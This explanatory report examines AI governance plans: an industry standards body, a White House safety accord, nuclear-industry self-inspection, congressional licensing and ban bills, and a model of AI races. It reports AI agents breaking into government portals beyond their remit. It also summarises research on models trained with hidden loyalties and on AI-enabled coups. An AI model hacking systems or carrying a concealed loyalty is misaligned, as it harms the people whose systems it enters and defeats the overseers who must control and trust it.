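While Congress debated exemptions and speed limits, the leading AI companies tried two kinds of supervision that needed no new law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their own standards body, and six companies signed voluntary safety promises at the White House. The nuclear industry has inspected its own plants since 1979 with some success, but a regulator has always had the power to shut those plants down.

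### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for the standards body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the plan with Anthropic and Google. Their representatives had been meeting since July, according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026).

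The plan has become weaker since then. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all favoured a body that could certify developers and limit access to systems it considered too dangerous. The companies wanted federal oversight of it. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the companies would have to set up the body without the government.

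The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Nobody had reported a launch by early December.

The authority's standards would be voluntary and would cover tests before release, the reporting of safety incidents, and the qualifications of outside auditors. The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a Hong Kong news report from 信報財經新聞. In late September the companies were still discussing who could join, whether the authority would test models itself, and how it would divide the work with existing organisations. One of those is the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies founded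 with Microsoft in 2023.

The companies have not said who would pay for the authority, who would vote, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules. Voting may matter most to competitors. If only the three founders could vote, they could choose tests that they already pass and that would be expensive for a newcomer. If every developer had one vote and forty start-ups joined, the start-ups could weaken the tests.

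FINRA has more power over its members than the AI authority would have under the companies' current plan. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A developer that the AI authority expelled could keep selling its models, and one that the authority treated unfairly would have no agency to appeal to.

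### The accord of September 29

Trump signed the White House accord with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The two-page document is called both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch that day, but Microsoft did not sign.

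*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four parts. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

| Part | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
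| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors read the reports and make sure that someone acts on them | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that an auditor must be hired by the end of the year but has no deadline for finishing. The word "aim" comes from the White House's own statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

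The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out AI safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its four steps into law.

### What happens on a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not say what those consequences would be. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the companies.

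Görgen mainly objects that the auditors report to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives their findings or can punish anyone. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the related concern that the companies are choosing their own evaluators. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor could honestly report that a company had met a very low one. The Standards Authority could fix this by writing common standards and certifying the auditors, but Görgen notes that nobody has explained how the two arrangements would work together.

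OpenAI's recent record suggests why it matters who sees the reports. In mid-2026 its agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company did not notice until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. In August OpenAI learned that another agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. By Görgen's account, it told the Australian government on September 10 and then left the case off a list of incidents that it published days later. A good auditor might have discovered that OpenAI was failing to monitor its agents, but under the accord the auditor would have reported this to OpenAI's directors, who could have kept it from Australia, as the company at first kept the break-in.

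The accord may still do some good, because a director who has read an auditor's warning can't easily claim ignorance later. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and in a case like that the plaintiffs' lawyers would want to see any warning the board had ignored. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies already take some of the promised measures or had promised them before, so the accord will probably change less than the list suggests.

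The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary arrangements to regulation, gave the accord a qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

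*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also asked Congress for legislation. They wanted rules on AI safety and transparency that would not shield the leading companies from competition. This position is useful because it separates regulating the companies from protecting them, which the companies' critics often conflate. Congress could require audits of every large developer without giving any of them an antitrust waiver or protection from lawsuits. The attorneys general also have an interest in preserving their own powers, since they enforce state consumer and competition law.

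Chen worries that Congress might copy the accord into law without adjusting it for small companies, which the fixed costs would burden most. An exemption like the one Anthropic proposed in June would largely solve this, but the accord doesn't contain one.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, nuclear utilities could see that they might all lose their plants because of one company's mistakes. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and Bhardwaj's phrase about the AI companies echoes that title.

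INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. Some of them work for other utilities, so they know what a well-run control room looks like. The team watches operators and maintenance crews for about two weeks, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The report goes to the utility and stays confidential.

The ratings were confidential, but at a yearly meeting INPO's president showed the chief executives how their plants compared, and Rees describes how much they disliked looking bad in front of one another. A bad rating also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, took the ratings into account when it set premiums. The insurer required its members to belong to INPO, and the NRC required plant owners to carry insurance, so a utility could not realistically leave INPO.

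Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company that its management of the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the two top executives left within months. Rees concludes that INPO owed much of its influence to the regulator behind it.

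Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in INPO's first decade, falling from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to one or two in 1990. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so INPO can't take all the credit. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed.

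AI companies would find INPO's method hard to copy because they compete with one another. In the 1980s most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would win customers. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI could learn training methods worth billions of dollars. AI companies would need inspectors from outside the industry, who would be less likely to steal secrets but less likely to know how the best laboratories work.

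AI companies also have less to fear from each other's accidents than nuclear plant owners do. The NRC's pause in licensing after Three Mile Island affected the whole nuclear industry. Under a 1975 change to the Price-Anderson Act, an accident at one plant can also require the owners of all the others to help compensate the victims. The Hugging Face hack had no comparable effect on OpenAI's competitors. Congress could create a similar shared interest by making large AI developers pay into a common fund for victims, which would give them a financial reason to inspect each other properly.

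The biggest difference is that the accord has no equivalent of the NRC, which shut down Philadelphia Electric's plant because the company ran it badly. The Trump administration can hurt an AI company: it took Anthropic's models off the market in June, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is one of the task force's vice chairs. But an AI company can't tell whether a bad audit would lead to a government restriction, or whether a good one would prevent it, so the government's power gives it little extra reason to take the audit seriously.

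### Whether a voluntary body can keep rivals out

A voluntary standard can stop a company from selling a product only if governments, insurers or large customers refuse to deal with companies that don't meet it. That happened to the makers of plastic conduit, the pipe that carries electrical wires through a building. In 1980 a private association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, but makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

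The association's code was not binding on its own, but many state and local governments copied it into law, many insurers would not cover buildings that departed from it, and many contractors would not use a product it left out. A manufacturer of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel makers' campaign as protected lobbying.

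The Standards Authority could acquire the same kind of power. If Congress adopted OpenAI's proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated systems, and the government recognised only auditors the authority had approved, a developer without the authority's approval could not sell to the federal government. Congress could go further and write the authority's standards into law, much as cities did with the electrical code.

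Insurers might rely on the authority's certificate even if no law required it. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over what its chatbots do. An insurer that has to cover such claims and can't judge a model itself would be tempted to trust the certificate, and a hospital or bank might do the same before buying. These precautions are sensible if the certificate measures safety, and it is fine for a dangerous model to lose customers. But a safe model that can't get a certificate could lose them too.

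A shortage of auditors could keep developers out even if the founders didn't want to exclude anyone. Suppose the authority approved five auditing firms and each could handle two developers at a time. An eleventh developer would have to wait, however safe its models were. The shortage would work like a quota, although nobody had set one. The six signers of the accord all have to hire an auditor by December 31, so they will be at the front of the queue.

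The founders would be a cartel in the legal sense if they agreed to use the authority's tests to keep competitors out. Even if they behaved honestly, the market could become a cartel in the looser sense if a government made the authority's approval compulsory. Neither had happened by early December 2026. Microsoft had not signed the accord and remained free to develop and sell models.

The risk depends largely on rules that the companies have not yet published. To limit it, the rules would have to let developers who are not founders join and vote, and let someone outside the industry hear appeals, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for brokers. Governments and insurers could also protect newcomers by accepting equivalent evidence of safety from any competent auditor, including those the authority had not approved.

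## Proposals in Congress and elsewhere for a public AI commission

Several members of Congress want a public body with legal power over advanced AI, which neither the White House accord nor the companies' standards body would provide. The strictest plan would require federal permission to build a powerful model and punish evasion with up to 20 years in prison. None of the plans limits the number of developers, although the pause on new data centres that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants could have a similar effect. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (December 2026) described AI bills as still sitting in committee. Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

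### The Hawley-Blumenthal plans and the ATOMIC Act

In September 2023, four months after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a short framework for an AI law. Developers would have needed a licence for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for models used in high-risk settings, such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, would have issued the licences and audited applicants. The framework set no fines. It relied on lawsuits by people harmed by AI, and it would have stopped AI companies from invoking Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

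GPT-4 was the leading model at the time, but many developers can now match it. A law written around that example would cover far more companies than the few at the frontier.

The two senators introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would not create a licensing body. The Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill has no penalty for bad results, so a company could still sell a model that did badly in the tests.

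The minimum fine would hurt a small company much more than a large one. Anthropic has recently taken in about $186 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would be roughly 0.5 per cent of its revenue. A company with revenue of $50 million a year would owe that entire amount after 50 days. Few companies that small can afford a training run of 10^26 operations today, but more could if training became cheaper.

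The bill also requires the energy secretary to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight. The department would have to prepare options for controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if it seemed likely to arrive. The bill lists nationalisation as one option, though the senators did not propose to nationalise anything now. Nationalisation would be close to the AEC's original system, in which the government owned the plants.

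Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act in July 2026. The bill would not create a commission, although its name suggests a revival of the AEC. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Energy Department laboratories would test the largest developers' models for nuclear-related risks, such as giving out sensitive information or getting around safeguards. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually until the programme ended after seven years.

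One of Maloy's aides said the testing was "not putting guardrails" on AI, and that lawmakers would discuss those later. According to KSL, the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model generating restricted data. Such data is secret from the moment it is created, so a chatbot could work out a detail of weapon design that neither its developer nor its user had clearance to read. This is a good reason for the laboratories to do the testing, since their staff have the clearance and can recognise a correct answer.

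### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants a regulator with much wider powers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from 2025, would turn the government's AI Safety Institute into an independent agency that issued three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 operations, and would have to submit plans for managing its risks and shutting it down.
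- A data centre or cloud company would need a compute licence if its machines could do more than 10^17 operations a second. It would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were.
- A business that built an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare what the application was for.

These thresholds are low. A training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, a tenth of the estimate for a run at Biden's reporting threshold. About 250 of the same chips would reach the data-centre threshold but would need more than three years to finish that run. Many universities and small cloud companies would therefore need a licence for machines that could not train a covered model in a reasonable time. Biden's 2023 order required reports only from clusters a thousand times as powerful.

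ControlAI's reason is that unlicensed developers might otherwise misuse large amounts of computing power. A developer could, for instance, spread a training run over many small sites. That is a real problem, but requiring the smallest data centres to register and report would probably be enough.

The application licence could affect many more businesses than the other two, since thousands of companies build products on other companies' models. ControlAI wants it because a developer might get a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then sell it for others. Applications similar to ones already licensed would get automatic approval, which would help most small businesses. A company with a really new product would have to wait, although competition policy usually tries to encourage such companies.

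A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model or application, but the brief does not mention fines. The proposal would also ban some things even for licensed developers, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI systems that improve other AI systems. The second ban would restrict the leading companies more than any of the licences, because they already use AI to help build its successors. The brief contains little that OpenAI or Anthropic would want, although some critics think licensing benefits incumbents.

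ControlAI suggests funding the agency with fees from the companies it regulates, which is how the Food and Drug Administration gets part of its budget. Sunstein raises the same possibility for his commission but is undecided. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects nearly all its budget in fees from many licensees. An agency funded by five frontier developers could lose a fifth of its income by revoking one licence, so it might hesitate to do so. ControlAI's agency would have many more companies to charge, which is one advantage of its low thresholds.

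### Khanna's call for an agency like the NRC

In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has five commissioners, no more than three from one party. A company needs its approval to build or run a reactor, and the NRC can fine the company or shut the reactor down. It does not limit the number of licences. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Khanna has also asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

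Blake Scholl, who runs the supersonic aircraft company Boom, objects that the NRC blocked nuclear power. Falling demand and high construction costs explain much of the decline in reactor orders, though Scholl could answer that the NRC's rules helped to raise those costs. More recent licences are a better test of his claim. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC approved 14 new reactors at eight sites. Utilities finished two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They either never started or abandoned the other twelve, mainly because construction cost too much and natural gas was cheap.

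Scholl's objection is stronger as a complaint about speed. The NRC took almost four years to approve the Vogtle reactors, from March 2008 to February 2012. A utility can accept that wait for a plant that will run for decades, but an AI model would be obsolete long before its licence arrived. Khanna's supporters could reply that Congress can set a deadline for an AI agency, and that Trump's June order already limits the government's early look at a new model to 30 days. A deadline would answer most of Scholl's objection if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

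### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the strictest bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways: as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and as AI capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity".

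Below that level, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such a system. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before release. A board of experts would advise the department but not make the decisions.

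A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

Penalties like these make the definitions important, and the first one is vague. The best current models already match skilled people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and writing. An official could decide that this is a "broad range of tasks" and order a company to destroy a product that millions of people use, or could decide that no existing model comes close. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans. Any model that can play poker well can deceive humans in some sense, so the department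 would have to specify what kind of deception counts.

When the pause ends depends on the executive branch. A president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it early by hurrying through a few weak rules and declaring the department ready. Congress could avoid both problems by setting a date for the pause to end and minimum standards for the rules.

Opponents, including some in the technology industry, argue that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for regulation, but it does not address the worry about China. Sanders comes closer by pointing out that Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements on superintelligence, but the American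 pause would begin before anyone had negotiated one.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports safety rules, gave the sponsors credit but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Cappelletti also reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress.

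The bill does not appear to protect incumbents, because smaller developers could keep training models below 10^25 operations and, as methods improved, catch up with leaders held back by the pause. The bill would, however, increase the government's power over the companies. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in June would impose a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public investment fund. If that fund held AI shares, the government would profit from the companies whose charters it controlled. Critics of licensing fear this merging of state and corporate power.

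### Sunstein's commission and the president's power to dismiss

Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, published his proposal twelve days before the Sanders-Casar bill. His AI Regulatory Commission would investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules and impose fines that companies could challenge in court. It could also issue emergency orders against an imminent or catastrophic threat. He says it "might" have the power to license developers but is not sure that it should, and he does not suggest limiting their number.

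His commission might also have to weigh costs and benefits before making a rule. American regulators normally do this, but the results are unreliable when the harm is enormous and nobody knows how likely it is. If an AI accident would do $10 trillion of damage, a rule that removes a one-in-1,000 chance of it is worth $10 billion. If the chance was one in 100,000, the same rule is worth $100 million. Nobody can check either probability, so an agency could justify or reject almost any rule by choosing between them.

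Sunstein would prefer an independent commission, meaning one whose members the president cannot dismiss just for making unwelcome decisions. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted an independent body in 2023, and ControlAI proposes staggered terms and a near-equal balance between the parties, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. They worry that a president who can fire the people who issue licences can pressure them to refuse one to a company he dislikes, a concern that is easy to understand after the events of 2026.

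In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. In 2020 the Court refused to extend that protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gave people designing new agencies another reason to prefer a commission with several members. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the FTC, telling her only that keeping her was "inconsistent" with his administration's priorities. In June 2026 the Court upheld her dismissal 6–3 and overturned the 1935 ruling (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

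The law that created the NRC protects its commissioners in much the same words as the trade commission's, and critics expect presidents to use the ruling against the NRC, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. An AI agency modelled on the NRC would therefore probably not be independent, regardless of its statute. Sunstein notes that the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few other bodies, but he thinks Congress probably could not create an independent AI commission.

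He suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, though breaking it would embarrass the president. It would work best under a president who was unlikely to dismiss commissioners without cause anyway.

Firing commissioners could also shut out new companies by accident. A commission cannot make decisions without a minimum number of members, and the National Labor Relations Board fell below its minimum in January 2025 when Trump fired one of its members. If that happened to an AI commission, companies with licences could keep operating while every newcomer waited. Congress could make approval automatic after a deadline, but a president could then let dangerous models through by firing enough commissioners to prevent a decision.

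There is also a respectable argument against independence. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and control over a technology with military uses is a lot of power to give five unelected people. In Sunstein's own design, the commission would consult the defence and foreign secretaries in some cases. The Sanders-Casar bill does not attempt independence, since the president could always dismiss the head of a cabinet department.

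Even if Congress can't protect the commission's members from dismissal, it can still protect their decisions with the safeguards proposed after the June restrictions, such as written reasons and quick court review. These would help a company prove that the commission had refused it a licence for political reasons. They now matter more than whether the commission has one head or five members, because the president can probably dismiss either.

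### Slotkin's joint committee

The president cannot dismiss members of Congress, so a congressional committee could supervise AI without this problem. On December 7, Slotkin (2026) called for a Joint Committee on AI, like the one for nuclear energy in the 1940s, with members from both parties and both chambers and "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight". The Center for American Progress proposes a similar committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, aimed at the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

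A joint committee could draft laws, question officials and demand documents, but it could not issue or veto licences. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which a committee can't do alone. Slotkin's "full power" must therefore mean the power to send bills to both chambers, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

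The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is an awkward model for anyone who wants to slow a technology down, because it usually pushed the AEC to build faster. Its members became experts, but few others in Congress could challenge them, and critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry. Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee could also grow too close to its industry, since companies would have only one small group of legislators to win over. Its main advantage is that it could act without the jurisdictional disputes that arise when a dozen committees share responsibility.

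Slotkin also wants an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centres and on sales of powerful chips to China, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026) adds that her plan includes an oversight agency and an AI Bill of Rights. Of the three pauses, the one on data centres would help incumbents the most, because a new company could not build its own and would have to rent from the present owners, several of which are its competitors. A pause that lasted for years would work rather like a quota.

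A commission can also be a temporary group that only gives advice. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes one that would include legislators, AI developers and independent experts and make its first report within six months. Baird, who advised Biden's commerce secretary, cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. Six months is a long time at the current pace of AI, but she also wants some measures immediately, including government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies.

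### The designs compared

The table compares these plans by the five features that a government could adopt separately. Khanna's row describes the NRC, the model for his plan. None of the plans would let companies agree to slow down, which separate measures such as the Banks-Schiff bill address.

| Design | Permit | Limit on number | Secrecy rules | Company agreements | State ownership or direction |
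|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Yes | No | Export limits | No | No |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | No, but compulsory tests | No | Classified tests | No | Nationalisation as a future option |
| ControlAI, 2025 | Yes, three kinds | No | Security rules for licensees | No | Shutdown orders |
| Khanna, 2026 | Yes | No | Plant security details | No | Shutdown orders |
| ATOMIC Act, 2026 | No, only tests | No | Protection for trade secrets | No | No |
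| Sunstein, 2026 | Perhaps | No | Perhaps a classified risk report | No | Emergency orders |
| Sanders-Casar, 2026 | Yes, a charter | No | Export controls | No | Ban, pause and destruction orders |
| Slotkin, 2026 | Not from the committee | No, but no new data centres during the pause | Limits on chip exports | No | Pause |

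## Whether fewer developers would make AI safer

None of the plans in Congress would cap the number of AI developers. Some safety researchers think having fewer would be safer, for reasons unrelated to protecting incumbents. Others who are just as worried about AI think it would be more dangerous, because whoever controlled the only advanced systems could use them to seize power.

### Racing, theft and inspection

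A company that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. The fewer competitors it has, the less it risks by waiting. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first".

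Coxon's complaint only partly supports a limit. He was talking mainly about two companies, and both would get a licence under almost any limit, so cutting the number of developers from ten to three would not stop them from racing each other.

Each developer is also another place from which someone could steal a model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. Stopping a foreign government would take the fourth or fifth level. Staff might have to accept intrusive vetting, leave their phones outside and work in windowless rooms. A government could impose these measures on three companies more easily than on ten. But one big project would attract more determined thieves, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out, and if it hired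 everyone from the companies it replaced, just as many people could leak information.

Inspectors are scarce too. Suppose the government could find 60 people able to examine a frontier developer. It could send 20 to each of three companies, which is the size of the nuclear industry's own inspection teams, or only six to each of ten. The main obstacle to hiring more would be competition from the companies themselves. Money would be a smaller obstacle, since 200 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, or about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

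### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

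A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, sets how much skill matters to winning. Skill decides the race when µ is large, but a careless team can beat a much more skilful one when µ is small.

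Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case nobody knows anyone's capability, so all n teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains 0.01 × s × e/µ. But the cut also makes the wins it would have had anyway more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.01/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(e × n). If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each has less to lose by taking risks because it was less likely to win anyway.

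The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas when e = 1 and µ = 2. Nobody knows the real values, so only the pattern matters.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

The risk rises with the number of teams. It also rises when the teams know more, which surprised the three researchers. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

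More teams can even reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win, and only weak teams take risks. With several teams, it is unlikely that all are weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to knowing nothing, since nobody could say how hard AI would be to build. AI companies now publish test scores, and customers compare new models within hours. The last column therefore probably fits best today, although companies know less about each other's unreleased models. If so, an inspector who publishes how close the rivals are could make the race worse. That gives a safety reason as well as a commercial one for some of the cuts Anthropic made to METR's October report. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge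 that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

Reducing the number of teams is only one way to lower the risk. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.3 are as safe as three with an enmity of 1. Rivals could reduce enmity by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. The law could also set a minimum safety level. If it could hold every team to a level of 0.9, the risk would be 10 per cent with either three teams or ten. This is a reason to prefer permits with strict conditions to a quota, if inspectors can enforce those conditions on ten companies.

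The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and can learn from accidents like the Hugging Face hack. It leaves out customers who might avoid a dangerous product and regulators who might step in. It also counts any working AI as a success, even if the winner then uses it to rule everybody else.

### Concentrated power

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, weighed the case for merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. AGI means AI about as capable as people at nearly all mental work. Forethought's best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though the group said it was very uncertain.

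Competing developers have the skill to notice each other's wrongdoing and a motive to point it out. Competition also pushes them to sell their best models widely and cheaply, while a sole developer could keep its best model for itself. A single project would probably also be closer to the government, since the president would not have to divide his attention among several companies.

These reasons apply less to a limit of three or four. Three companies could still expose each other and compete for customers, so going from ten to three might do much less harm than going from three to one. But if all three depended on the same government for their licences, they might not dare to expose something the government was doing with one of them.

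Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a coup would take far fewer people if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them could block it by refusing.

The paper describes three main dangers. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. A company executive could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might spread as the army and civil service adopted the model. Or a few people could have sole use of a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Having only a few developers makes the last two more likely, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty, and fewer would have their own model to defend themselves with.

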